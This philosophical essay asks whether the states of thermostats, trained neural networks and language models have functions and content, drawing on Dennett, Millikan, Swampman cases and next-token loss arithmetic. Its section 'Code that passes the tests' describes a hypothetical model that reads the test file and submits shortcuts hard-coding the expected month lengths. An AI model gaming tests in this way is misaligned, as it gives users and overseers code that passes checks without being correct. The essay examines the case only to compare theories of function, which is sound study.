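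Now someone ships the machine to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints made Panamanian quarter-balboas out of the same stock as US quarters, and a standard vending machine can't distinguish the two coins. In the United States, accepting a quarter-balboa was a mistake. If a Panamanian drinks company has chosen the machine to detect quarter-balboas, accepting one is now correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

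Dennett, following Millikan, says that what the machine's state means when it accepts its first coin in Panama depends on why the machine is there. If the company chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, its state is correct the first time someone inserts one. If it arrived through a shipping error, its first acceptance means nothing, though the company may soon notice how useful it is and adopt it. A counter recording more than a million American coins wouldn't obviously change the answer.

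Dennett expects philosophers such as Fodor and Searle to accept all this as a harmless way of talking about a machine, but he disagrees with them about people. Suppose Jones is taken without his knowledge to a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to a different species, and he sees one. Fodor and Searle would say that there is a fact about whether he wrongly believes that it is a horse or correctly believes that it is one of the other animals. Dennett thinks that what Jones's state means, like what the two-bitser's state means, depends on what it is for, and that if this doesn't settle which belief he has, nothing else does.

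To support this, Dennett asks us to imagine someone who wants to live in the twenty-fifth century and has a robot built to carry their sleeping body safely until 2401. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and form alliances with other robots, some of which may persuade it to do things its owner would have hated. If machines can have only derived content, then so can all the robot's plans and beliefs, however clever it is. But Richard Dawkins described living things as survival machines that natural selection has built for the benefit of their genes. Dennett argues that if being designed to preserve something else makes the robot's content derived, then ours is derived too.

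The obvious reply is that natural selection has no content of its own to pass on. The eye evolved without any thought about predators, whereas a thermostat's engineer thinks about rooms. Dennett himself says that the process of natural selection involves no representation at all, though he also speaks of what Mother Nature "had in mind". If "derived" means "got from something else that has content", then human content that comes from natural selection is what teleosemanticists call original content, not derived content.

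Nanay also objects that "derived" must mean, at least, that something external explains the content. Dennett therefore needs natural selection to explain why human beings have the traits they have, and some philosophers of biology deny that it can. Elliott Sober imagines an animal with two offspring. A mutation gives the daughter a useful trait, which she passes on to her offspring, while her brother lacks the trait and dies. Sober says that mutation and inheritance, rather than selection, explain why the grandchild has the trait, because the grandchild would have had it even if its uncle had survived. Neander replies that selection helps explain traits when its effects accumulate over many generations.

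This objection is less damaging than it looks. Nanay accepts that Dennett needs to explain only why content is present in the human population, not why any particular person has it, and that selection might explain the first without explaining the second. Nanay still worries about Sober's claim that selection eliminates but never creates. If that claim undermined Dennett's explanation of our minds, it would also be a problem for teleosemantics, which uses selection to explain the functions of our minds.

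*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) separates four claims that Dennett seems to make: humans lack original content, they have only derived content, there is no distinction between the two, and there is no original content at all. It argues that he establishes none of them for the contents of thoughts. The claims are also hard to reconcile, because if there is no distinction between original and derived content, it is unclear what it could mean to say that humans have only the derived kind.

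Dennett's robot is still a problem for anyone who thinks that a machine's content is less real because it is derived. Suppose a robot and an animal find their way around equally well and make the same mistakes. The only difference is that intelligent engineers designed the robot, while evolution, which has no intelligence, designed the animal. It would be strange if having intelligent designers made the robot's mistakes less real. Searle could answer that he is concerned with understanding, which behaviour doesn't guarantee. But teleosemanticists can't give this answer if, like Papineau, they think that a state can have content without consciousness or understanding.

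### Made on purpose, or read that way?

People who say that a thermostat's content is only derived may mean that its function originated in someone's intention, or that it has a function only while someone interprets it as having one. The first doesn't imply the second. A child may exist because a couple decided to have one, but the child doesn't stop existing when they stop thinking about the decision. A reader commenting on the blog post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* makes the same distinction, calling content original if no other content brought it about, and intrinsic if it doesn't depend on interpretation.

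Some representations do depend on people continuing to interpret them. If someone describing a football match at dinner says that the salt cellar is the goalkeeper, it stands for the goalkeeper only as long as the people at the table treat it that way.

A thermostat seems to be different. Suppose the owner of the house dies and nobody visits for a year. Every evening a timer turns on the lamp, which warms the strip to 24 degrees, so the heating stays off although the room is at 17. Nobody is interpreting the thermostat. But on a historical theory of function, it keeps its function because its history hasn't changed, and the open switch is still false. Someone who thinks its content depends on interpretation has to say that the switch stopped being false when its last user died. They could reply that we interpret the thermostat when we imagine the house. But we also interpret dinosaurs when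 we study fossils, and it doesn't follow that their hearts had no function before there were palaeontologists.

Dretske's remark that the strip would have meant something else if our purposes had been different is about where its function came from. It doesn't show that the strip loses that function when we stop thinking about it. The vending machine is less clear, because Dennett says that only the shared intentions of its makers, owners and users make it a detector of quarters, which suggests that they have to keep having those intentions. But in his account of the first coin in Panama, the old machine gets a new function because the company chose it for a purpose. The person who chose it could forget the choice the next day, so the example doesn't show that anyone has to keep it in mind.

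Makers don't have to think about each thing their machines represent either. *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, a paper by the philosopher Dan Ryder, describes an imaginary machine that makes scale models. If someone puts a hat into it, it makes a mould, shrinks the mould and fills it with plastic. The model represents the shape of that hat because that hat was in the machine and the machine is designed to copy shapes. It doesn't misrepresent the hat's colour, because the machine isn't supposed to copy colours. The designer may never have seen the hat. Similarly, the engineer who designed the thermostat had never heard of this living room, but the open switch still misrepresents this room.

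Ryder also discusses Dretske's example of a whirlwind that assembles an exact copy of his Toyota out of scattered matter. The needle of the copy's fuel gauge moves with the level of petrol, but Dretske says it doesn't represent the level, because nothing gave it that function. If a driver found the car and started using the gauge, it would get a function in the way the vending machine did. Anyone who thinks the needle was right or wrong before the driver used it will reject Dretske's view, along with historical theories of function in general.

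If the historical theories are right, a thermostat's content can be derived and still not be a matter of interpretation, and it can be a fact that the open switch is false.

### A thermostat that adjusts itself

Some controllers adjust to the house they are in. Suppose the owner wants the room at 20 degrees by 7 a.m., and the room is always at 11 when the boiler comes on. The controller starts the boiler some minutes before 7 and runs it continuously until then. At 7 it checks the temperature. The next day it starts the boiler five minutes earlier for every degree the room was below 20, or five minutes later for every degree above.

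In this house the boiler warms the room by a tenth of a degree per minute. On the first day the controller starts 60 minutes early and the room reaches 17 degrees, which is three degrees short. The next day the controller starts 75 minutes early and the room reaches 18.5. On the third day it starts 82.5 minutes early and the room reaches 19.25. The error halves every day, and the stored number settles at about 90. If the owner then insulates the loft, so that the room warms faster, the stored number will be too high until the controller adjusts it again.

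The maker gave the controller the function of finding whatever number suited the house, though nobody at the factory chose 90 or knew anything about the house. On Millikan's theory, the number therefore has a derived proper function, like the chameleon's purple and yellow checks. Its function is to get the room to 20 degrees by 7, and this still derives from the maker's intention.

In a letter to Dennett, Dretske said that an artefact could acquire original content but couldn't have it when first made. Its engineers can only assign functions to its states, but once it has learned from its surroundings, some of its states may have natural functions. Dennett objects, as Fodor did, that there is no principled way to say when the learning is over. He adds that if learning can give states functions, natural selection should be able to give them to innate states.

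This controller's learning does not always carry out its owner's wish to have the room at 20 degrees, because feedback can also preserve a stored number that neither the owner nor the maker wants. Suppose the lamp now comes on before dawn, so at 7 the strip is seven degrees warmer than the room. The controller starts the boiler later and later, until the stored number settles at 20 minutes. The room is then only 13 degrees at 7, but the strip is at 20, so the controller makes no further change.

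The number is failing if its function comes from the maker, because the room is cold, but succeeding if its function comes from what the feedback has preserved it for, because it persists by getting the strip to 20 degrees. The maker never assigned that second function, and it isn't obvious that the feedback can. On Garson's theory, a thing gets a function by lasting longer than others in a population, and here a single number goes up and down. A controller that tried several start times each week and kept the one with the best result would come closer to meeting that condition. Even then, Millikan could say that the number also has the function of warming the room, because the maker built the feedback for that purpose. The number would then have two functions but be performing only one. If the owner moves the lamp, the number will climb back towards 90 and perform both.

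## Does training a neural network give its states functions?

The self-adjusting thermostat changed one stored number in response to its errors. Engineers train a neural network in much the same way, but a large network has billions of such numbers, called weights. The network turns an input into an output through many layers of simple calculations, and the weights determine how much each number in one layer affects the numbers in the next. Engineers don't choose the final values of the weights. If the states inside a trained network have functions, those functions probably come from training, so it matters whether training is enough like natural selection to produce them.

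### How training changes a network

Training usually starts from random weights. A formula called the loss measures how bad the network's outputs are. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Every weight then changes by the same rule:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Because of the minus sign, this method, called gradient descent, changes each weight in the direction that would reduce the loss.

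The thermostat's controller follows this rule if we take its loss to be the square of the difference between the room's temperature and 20 degrees. On the first day it starts the boiler 60 minutes early and the room is three degrees too cold, so the loss is 9. Each extra minute adds a tenth of a degree, which reduces the loss at a rate of 2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 per minute, so the gradient is −0.6. With a step size of 25, the new number is 60 − 25 × (−0.6) = 75, which is how many minutes early the controller started the boiler on the second day.

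In pre-training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be only part of a word). The loss is high if the model gave the actual next word a low probability. In an example from Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), the model is given the first sentence of *Anna Karenina* up to "unhappy in its own" and learns to give a higher probability to "way". A full training run repeats this kind of adjustment over an enormous amount of text.

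### One network and no offspring

The kind of natural selection that shaped hearts needs a population whose members differ and have offspring. Trial-and-error learning needs only one animal, but the animal has to try different things. A rat, for example, sniffs, scratches and presses a lever, then presses the lever more often because doing so brought food. Pre-training, by contrast, changes a single network whose weights have no offspring, and the computer calculates each change without trying out the alternatives.

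*Optimisation selective versus predictive*, a blog post, lists gradient descent as a selective process. One commenter objects that gradient descent involves no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection, and no competition. Another replies that it selects among all the small steps the network could take next, which compete on how much each would reduce the loss. But the steps not taken are only possibilities, whereas the antelopes with less efficient haemoglobin existed and were outcompeted because of how their blood worked.

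Theories of function differ on how closely training must resemble natural selection to give a network's states functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that teleosemanticists usually accept functions from natural selection or from "some other similar process", which leaves open how similar it has to be. Neander's 1991 definition mentions genotypes and inclusive fitness, so taken literally it excludes networks. Millikan's direct proper functions require what Roloff calls a reproductive lineage, and the weights in a single training run do not form one. Garson doesn't require reproduction but still requires a population. Wright requires only that a thing is there because of what it does.

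Rosa Cao describes a proposal on which a trait's function is whatever it is under selection pressure to do now, regardless of its history. The present environment determines that pressure, much as electric charges determine the field around them. The proposal extends to learning, and it fits a network in training well because the gradient puts pressure on every weight at every step. Its implications for a finished model, whose weights no longer change, are less clear.

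Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial difference between training and natural selection is that mutations are random and changes to weights aren't. They argue that this doesn't matter to teleosemantics, because both processes have a clear goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. They seem right about randomness. If biologists discovered that radiation in the mountains made useful mutations of haemoglobin more common than harmful ones, they wouldn't conclude that haemoglobin isn't for carrying oxygen, as long as the useful forms still spread because they carried it well.

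Another problem is that gradient descent changes a weight because of the effect the change is calculated to have, whereas a mutation spreads because of effects it has already had. If training stopped after one step, the weight would have its new value because of a predicted effect.

But training continues, and the computer finds each new gradient by running the network with its current weights. Suppose a group of weights helps the model to predict "way" after "in its own". If these weights had started to make predictions worse, later training steps would have changed them. So they have their final values partly because of what they did during training, as Wright's formula requires.

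It isn't enough that a weight has survived training. A weight that makes no difference to the loss has a gradient of zero, so gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value, and it survives just as surely as a useful one. To have a function, a weight must be one that training would have changed if it had not had its effect. (Engineers often add a rule called weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Useless weights then shrink while useful ones hold their size, which is closer to the differential retention that Garson requires.)

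### Learning as a source of functions

Shea treats learning from feedback as a source of functions separate from natural selection. If people in an experiment earn points by touching a certain part of a screen, they keep touching it because doing so has earned points. This explains the habit whether or not we know why they want points. Near misses can also contribute, because an outcome close to the target may make an animal more likely to hit the target later. Gradient descent uses near misses too. It can raise the probability a model gives the correct word, "way", from 10 to 15 percent even if the model has never got the word right. Shea is describing organisms, but this type of explanation doesn't require nerves.

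A critic could say that pre-training is more like having a teacher who supplies the answer than like trying things out. But in reinforcement learning, which developers use in post-training, the model does try things out. It writes several answers to the same question, a person or a program scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. These answers compete and some lose, so even someone who thinks selection requires actual competition has a reason to accept that this part of training is selection.

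Engineers can also train a network by an evolutionary method. They make many slightly altered copies, score each one, and move the weights towards those of the better copies. If functions required a population, a state produced this way would have a function, but a similar state produced by gradient descent would not. Yet both would be there because states of that kind reduced the network's errors. It is hard to see why the unsuccessful copies should affect whether the surviving state has a function.

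Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe training as selection through learning, which stabilises the roles of a model's internal states. They say more cautiously that it can be argued to be the right kind of selection, at least to the same degree as for other artefacts. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, accepts that training has selected the way models process and respond to their inputs, but doubts that pre-training gives them functions involving the world.

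On Millikan's theory, a state can have a function even if training isn't a form of selection, because it can derive one from the program that produced it. Engineers designed the training program to produce networks with a low loss, and they keep copying it because it does. If the program produces a state as a way of lowering the loss, that state has the derived function of helping to lower it. But this function is very general. Shea makes a similar point about classical conditioning, which evolution has given only the broad function of tracking something useful. Feedback on particular tasks can explain why one state persists and not another, so it gives the state that persists a more specific function.

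### What does training select?

Goldstein and Levinstein assign functions to configurations of weights. But they attribute truth conditions to activations, the temporary patterns of numbers that occur while a network processes a prompt. Training can't select an activation in the way it selects a weight, because each activation occurs once and is gone when the calculation ends.

A single weight is unlikely to have an interesting function, because its effect depends on many other weights. The closest thing in a network to an organ is a circuit, a group of weights that together carry out some identifiable step, such as copying a name from earlier in the text. A circuit has the function of copying names if its weights have their present values because, together, they copied names. This can be true even though gradient descent adjusts individual weights and researchers identify the circuit only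 afterwards, just as hearts have a function even though natural selection doesn't select them separately from the rest of the animal.

An activation can then get a derived function from the circuit that produces it, just as the pattern on a chameleon's skin gets one from the pigment mechanism. A prompt that nobody has written before may produce an activation that has never occurred before, and that activation can still have a function, as a bee's first dance at 40 degrees does. Coelho Mollo and Millière speak of training as reinforcing activation patterns themselves. This makes sense if it means that training strengthens the network's tendency to produce patterns of a certain kind in certain circumstances.

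Whole models also undergo selection. A company may train five, release one, and keep it on the market because customers like its friendly manner. People are then selecting from a real population of models. But the friendly manner doesn't show what a circuit for arithmetic is supposed to do, just as the glow of the voltmeter's dial doesn't show what its needle is for.

### Code that passes the tests

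A programmer wants a model to write correct code and trains it by reinforcement learning. One task is to write a function that returns the number of days in any month of any year. The programmer tests each answer on January, February and April 2023. The model can read the test file.

Suppose, out of ten answers, two are correct programs, five fail the tests, and three are shortcuts that list only the expected results, 31, 30 and 28. The correct programs and the shortcuts all pass, so they get the same reward. If training makes all passing answers more common in the same proportion, the model will eventually write a correct program 40 percent of the time and a shortcut 60 percent of the time. The shortcuts contain no answer for February 2024, but the tests don't cover that month.

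Suppose the model has an internal state, S, that occurs when a draft will pass the tests and makes the model submit it. Training strengthened S because submitting such drafts earned rewards. Later, S occurs and the model submits a shortcut. Whether S has failed to perform its function depends on which theory of function is correct.

| Theory | What S is supposed to do | Has S failed? |
|---|---|---|
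| Fodor's view of artefacts | Help to produce correct code, if it has a function at all | Yes |
| Selection through learning, as in Shea's theory | Get code submitted that passes the tests | No |
| Millikan's theory | Both | In one respect |
| Cummins's causal roles | Whatever it contributes to the capacity under study | It can't fail |
| Cao's present selection pressure | Whatever the present training rewards | No, unless the tests have changed |
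| Organisational accounts | Nothing, since the model doesn't maintain itself | No |

Fodor's view needs the qualification because the programmer intended the model to write correct code but had no intentions about S, and may never learn that S exists. On Millikan's theory, S can get one function from the programmer's intention and another from the training program. The intention has the function of bringing about correct code, and it leads to the training run that produces S. The training program has the function of producing whatever increases the reward. S increases the reward but doesn't help bring about correct code, much as the imaginary pipe cleaners were good for making toys but useless for cleaning pipes.

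If functions are based on selection, the training history supports saying that S is for submitting code that passes, even though the programmer wanted correct code. Some of the rewarded answers passed because they were correct, but others used the shortcut and passed without being correct, so passing is what all the rewarded answers had in common. The shortcut makes the history less ambiguous. If the model had never found it, every rewarded answer would have been correct, and the history would have fitted both functions equally well, like the history of toads at Fodor's pond.

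S is also a better candidate than the thermostat's strip for a machine state with a function that its makers didn't just assign. Nobody wanted S to approve shortcuts. The programmer did write the tests and decide to reward passing them, so a full explanation of S has to include the programmer's thoughts, just as an explanation of the pipe cleaners' success has to include what the teachers wanted. But those thoughts set up the selection without determining what it would favour.

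### Swampman

On a historical theory, an accidental copy of a person has a heart with no function, and the same problem arises for the copy's thoughts. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), mention creatures without an evolutionary history as a standard difficulty for teleosemantics. The best-known example is Donald Davidson's, which Peters (2014) retells in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*. Lightning destroys Davidson as he walks through a swamp, and by pure chance the matter around him forms an exact replica, called Swampman. The replica walks home, greets Davidson's friends and writes philosophy papers. On a historical theory, he has no beliefs, and nothing he thinks is true or false.

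Some teleosemanticists try to make this easier to accept. In *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, Lalor (1998) imagines that a clot blocks one of his arteries and a double of him appears at that moment. Both men clutch their chests. Lalor says that something has gone wrong with his own heart but not with the double's, which isn't supposed to do anything. He says we think the double's heart has failed because we compare him with human beings, when we could just as well compare him with some other species. A historical theorist can still agree that the double is about to die and needs a doctor, because being harmed is different from having a part that malfunctions.

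Another reply is that Swampman doesn't exist. Papineau compares him with an imaginary liquid that looks and behaves like water but isn't H2O. Imagining such a liquid doesn't show that water isn't H2O. Likewise, a theory of representation only has to fit creatures that actually exist. Papineau accepts that real Swampmen would be evidence against teleosemantics, though it might be reasonable to set aside a few of them to keep the theory simple.

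Peters argues that evolution has produced real creatures with the same problem, such as the first animal ever to have a representation. A mutation might give this animal an inner state that occurs when some predator is near and makes her hide. She survives, and her offspring inherit the state. By then it has a short history of selection, so on a historical theory it can represent the predator in the offspring. It can't do so in their mother, although she hides from the same predators in the same way. Peters adds that gradual evolution doesn't avoid the problem, since even a very simple representation must have had a first bearer.

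The historical theorist can accept that a new state does something useful before it has the function of doing it. This is less strange than saying the same about Swampman, because it affects only one of the animal's states, and only for a generation. But it still counts against the theory, and training makes such cases routine. Training can retain a network's state for doing something useful only after the state has done it, so each useful state's first successes come before it has the function.

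Lalor proposes a compromise on which Swampman has no thoughts when he appears but soon acquires some. Suppose there is a fly in front of him and he starts to wave his hand. He keeps waving it and following the fly with his eyes only because the fly is there. Lalor thinks the states that guide his hand are by then about the fly, because the contact has given them a causal reason to continue. Millikan and Neander disagree. As Lalor reports their view, nothing can start to learn unless evolution has already given it some basic functions, so Swampman can only acquire replicas of beliefs. If they are right, a network can't get functions from learning alone either, and its first ones must come from the training program and the people who designed it.

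In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, the AI researcher Abram Demski says that a symbol means what it has been optimised to reflect. On this view, a map is about a coastline because somebody drew it to fit the coast. The coastline isn't about the map, although each carries information about the other. Demski mentions that gradient descent optimised a language model, people optimised gradient descent, and evolution optimised people, but he doesn't think a theory of meaning must require the chain to end in evolution.

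Demski distinguishes two senses of "optimised". A thing is optimised in the historical sense if some process in its past optimised it. It is optimised in the structural sense if we can predict what it is like by assuming that it serves some purpose, whatever its origin. Swampman's thoughts are optimised only in the structural sense. The same is true of a cloud of gas whose atoms briefly happen to spell "1+1=2". If structural optimisation is enough for Swampman to have thoughts, the gas seems to mean something too. Demski treats the choice between the two senses as a choice between acceptable definitions.

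A commenter on the post suggests that Swampman differs from the gas because he has mechanisms that produce states and others that use them, while the gas has neither. This excludes the gas, but it doesn't explain what makes one of Swampman's states wrong. If his eyes send a "fly" signal when there is a pellet, we still need a reason to say that the mechanism is supposed to respond to flies.

### The same weights with a different past

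Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the Swampman thought experiment to language models. They imagine an untrained model, Swamp LLM, whose random starting weights happen to be identical to the final weights of a model that has gone through normal pre-training and post-training. Swamp LLM would answer every question just as the trained model does, but they deny that any of its states have functions or represent anything. They argue that without a history of selection, there is no objective basis for calling some of its outputs correct and others incorrect.

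Swamp LLM is at least as fictional as Swampman. A model with seven billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, has two to the power of 112 billion possible settings. But a very small network could have such a double. If it has 20 weights and each can only be 1 or −1, it has 1,048,576 possible settings, and sooner or later some student's random starting point will match a trained network. So Papineau's reply doesn't work for all machines. The historical theorist has to say that the student's network has no functions until someone trains it or keeps it because it works. This seems tolerable for 20 weights, though perhaps only because few people would credit either network with much content.

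Coelho Mollo and Millière add that Swamp LLM would begin to acquire functions as soon as somebody fine-tuned it, that is, trained it a little further. Presumably it would acquire them piecemeal. Training it only on recipes would give a training history to its circuits for cooking terms, but not to circuits used only for chess. A harder case arises if the model already does so well on the recipes that the gradient is zero and no weight changes. One could still say that the training kept the weights because of what they did, since it would have changed them if they had done badly. But this would mean that training can make a model's states capable of being false without changing any of its weights.

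In Coelho Mollo and Millière's other case, Lucky Pre-Training, one model goes through pre-training and post-training. A second model goes through pre-training only and, by an extraordinary coincidence, ends up with the same weights. They think pre-training can give some states functions, so those states would be representations in both models. States that got their functions from post-training would be representations only in the first model, even though the second has exact counterparts of them.

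So on this view, two models with identical files could be in the same state on the same prompt and write the same sentence, even though the state is false in one and has no truth value in the other. Since both models write the same thing, the state's content can't explain any difference in their output. It can help explain why the model whose state is false has that state, and why relying on it worked in the past. Someone who wants content to be among the present causes of behaviour will find this unsatisfactory, for people as well as for models.

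### Copying a model

Real duplicates of a model nearly always come from copying a file. Suppose a company copies its trained model to a thousand servers. None of the copies has been through training, but each has its weights because the original had them. If training had given the original different weights, the copies would have those weights too. Swamp LLM, by contrast, matches the trained model only by coincidence.

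Copying supplies the reproduction that Millikan's theory requires for direct functions and that training lacks. The thousand files are copies of an earlier one, and they exist partly because it answered questions well. The states that helped it do so can therefore have direct functions in the copies, as hearts do. But copying a file also reproduces weights that are useless or cause unwanted behavior. These don't get functions from being copied, just as making noise isn't a function of the heart, because the company would have copied the model just as readily without them.

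People can also copy a model because of its faults. If researchers keep the model that learned the shortcut to study cheating, later copies exist partly because S approves shortcuts. S may then have a new function in the laboratory, as the vending machine's coin tester did in Panama. If two companies further train copies of the same model on different tasks, the same circuit may come to have different functions in each, just as one species uses its forelimbs to fly and another to swim.

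Copying can also go wrong. Suppose training retained a circuit in the model because it identified leap years, and a fault on one server changes one of the circuit's weights, so that the copy on that server gives 28 days as the length of February 2024. The damaged circuit is still supposed to identify leap years, just as the malformed heart is still supposed to pump. If a random network happened to contain an identical circuit, it would give the same answer, but nothing in it would have malfunctioned.

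## Are the states of a text-trained model answerable to the text or to the world?

Suppose training retained a circuit in a language model because it helped to complete sentences about capital cities. The circuit's function might be to match what people write about capitals, or to match which cities really are capitals. The two usually agree, but a state that matches a common mistake is false only if the circuit's function is to match the facts. It is hardest to argue that a circuit has this function when the model has only been pre-trained, because only text has shaped it.

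### What next-token prediction rewards

In pre-training, the loss depends only on the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln(probability of the actual next token)

The loss is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. Training lowers the average loss over the training text.

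Imagine that the training text contains many sentences beginning "The capital of Australia is", and that 60 percent of them continue with "Sydney" and 40 percent with "Canberra", which is correct. (The proportions are invented, and each name counts as one token.) If the model gives Sydney 60 percent and Canberra 40 percent, its average loss on these sentences is

0.6 × (−ln 0.6) + 0.4 × (−ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67

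If it gives Canberra 99 percent and Sydney 1 percent, the average is

0.6 × (−ln 0.01) + 0.4 × (−ln 0.99) ≈ 2.77

So a model that is nearly certain of the right answer has about four times the average loss of one that copies the proportions in the text. A model that gives 99 percent to Sydney, the popular mistake, also does worse than the copying model, with an average loss of about 1.85. Matching the proportions in the text always gives the lowest average loss. The calculation doesn't depend on where Australia's government is, so all three losses would stay the same if it moved to Sydney tomorrow.

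A real model can also use the text before the sentence. Suppose a third of the sentences come from encyclopaedias and similar sources, where 90 percent name Canberra, and the rest come from casual sources, where only 15 percent do. Overall, 40 percent still name Canberra. A model that distinguishes the two kinds of source can predict Canberra with a probability of 90 percent in the first and 15 percent in the second, which lowers its average loss from 0.67 to 0.39. Training therefore rewards the model for tracking what kind of writer produced the text, even though no token gives this explicitly. But it still penalises the model for confidently predicting Canberra in a casual text.

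### The case for the text

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) that a model with only pre-training has no beliefs. They grant that its states may represent the world, and ask what standard those states have to meet. If you falsely imagine that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, the falsity doesn't make your imagining defective, but it would make a belief defective, even one that gave you confidence in the kitchen. A pre-trained model is supposed to capture its training data, so a state that contributes to the right probabilities meets its standard whether or not it is true. They conclude that such a state isn't a belief.

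They think this holds even if the model builds a world model, meaning an internal representation of the things the text describes and the people who wrote it. A simpler but inaccurate world model might be the best way to learn the data, and that world model would be doing exactly what it was supposed to do. They also don't think a world model ought to be consistent. Text from the internet contradicts itself, so requiring consistency would make it harder to learn.

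This conclusion leaves open that a pre-trained state might have a truth condition without being a belief, just as an imagining can be false without being defective. A state can also have a truth condition about the world even if it is only a means to something else. The toad's signal exists because it helped toads to feed and breed, and its accuracy mattered only as a means to that. Teleosemanticists can still say that the signal is about flies, because flies explain how snapping fed toads. For a language model, then, we have to ask whether explaining how a state lowered the loss requires mentioning the world, or only the text.

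This question makes it hard to say what is inaccurate about the inaccurate world model. Suppose one of the model's states pairs Australia with Sydney, and training retained it because so many writers make that mistake. Since the state's usefulness depends on what people write, on Millikan's theory it would be a true representation of what people write, not a false one of Australia's capital. (Mendelovici objected to this feature of teleosemantics, that it doesn't allow a basic representation to be useful, stable and always false.) The state could be false about Australia if it got its content from a wider rule, as a bee's dance does. For example, the model might have one general way of pairing countries with capitals, which worked for France and Poland because Paris and Warsaw are their capitals, but gives the wrong result for Australia.

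Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against a cruder argument that the states are answerable to the text. The argument is that since engineers trained the model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. They call this inference the redescription fallacy. A learning objective explains how a system came to be as it is, but it doesn't fully describe what the system does. Similarly, eyes evolved because they helped animals reproduce, but nobody would conclude that they do nothing else.

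A detailed teleosemantic analysis of a very simple language model, however, supports the view that its states are answerable to the text. Word2vec, which Tomáš Mikolov introduced in 2013, was one of the first widely used methods for producing word embeddings. In one version, the algorithm removes a word from a passage, such as "cup" from "she poured tea into a cup and drank it", and predicts it from the words on either side. It averages the embeddings of those words, compares the average with a list of numbers for each word in its vocabulary, and turns the results into probabilities. Gradient descent then adjusts the numbers to make "cup" more probable. After many passages, "cup" and "mug" have similar embeddings because they appear among similar words.

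Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies a consumer-based theory to this algorithm and concludes that embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe and direct at once. On this analysis, they describe facts about the contexts in which words appear, so the embedding of "cup" is about the word "cup", not about cups. This is plausible because predicting a missing word successfully requires only that the embeddings fit the way people use words. If everyone wrote about drinking tea from hats, an embedding that put "hat" close to "mug" would be correct.

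Mallory also argues that embeddings resemble bee dances in that transforming an embedding corresponds to transforming what it represents. In an early neural language model, Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen". If Mallory is right about what embeddings describe, a step like this presumably leads from facts about where the word "king" appears to facts about where "queen" appears, not to facts about actual queens.

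Word2vec is a relatively straightforward place to begin, according to the abstract of a talk at Umeå University, because it has no fine-tuning and no attention heads. Larger models use attention heads to combine information from different parts of a text. They also have many layers between their embeddings and their predictions, and the states in those layers may track something other than the contexts in which words appear.

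### How text carries information about the world

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment meant to show that text alone is not enough to learn meaning. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages, but doesn't know what they refer to. Then it cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. Many people feel that its messages about coconuts mean something only to the castaway who reads them.

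Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when someone asked it, for example, how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that current language models often answer such questions plausibly. They therefore consider a version in which the castaways never notice the switch. In this version, only intuition supports the claim that the octopus's messages are meaningless.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue against this intuition. They hold that a state can be about the world if it carries information about the world and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.

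They think the first condition is easy to meet, because what people write depends partly on what they have seen and done. Even word order often follows the order of events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". Indirect contact with something also seems to be enough for people to think about it. Most of us know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, yet our thoughts are about uranium.

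One difficulty, according to Williams (2025) in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, is that people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional. There is rarely a coconut nearby when someone writes "coconut", so the word is a poor sign that one is present. But a large collection of texts can still carry a lot of information about what coconuts are like.

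The second condition is harder to meet, since the loss rewards only prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that, in pre-training, tracking the world is often the most efficient way to predict text, because people can describe the same fact in many ways. Suppose there are 195 countries and 1,000 ways of phrasing a sentence that names a country's capital. A model that memorised every sentence would have to store 195,000 of them. One that stored each capital and each phrasing once would need only 1,195 items. Søgaard (2025) similarly argues in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that most language models can memorise only a small fraction of their training data and so have to predict the rest some other way. Training should therefore favour states that track whatever lies behind the different wordings.

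This is a strong reason to expect states that aren't tied to any particular wording, but it doesn't show what those states are about. The 195 items could be facts about countries and cities or facts about which names people write together, and the list is equally short either way. If most writers think Sydney is Australia's capital, storing "Sydney" may even be more efficient than storing "Canberra" along with a record of everyone who gets it wrong.

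Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions it performs by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately. The distinction suits a chatbot whose developers want accurate answers, since it produces those answers one token at a time. In pre-training, though, the order seems to be reversed, because training rewards only prediction, and tracking the world is at best a means to it. Snapping at flies spread among toads because flies fed them, but training on the same text would have produced exactly the same model even if all of the text had been false.

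One can defend the argument from pre-training without calling the function "ultimate", since tracking the world could give a state its content even if the tracking was only a means to prediction. But the argument needs a case in which we can explain successful prediction only by mentioning something other than words.

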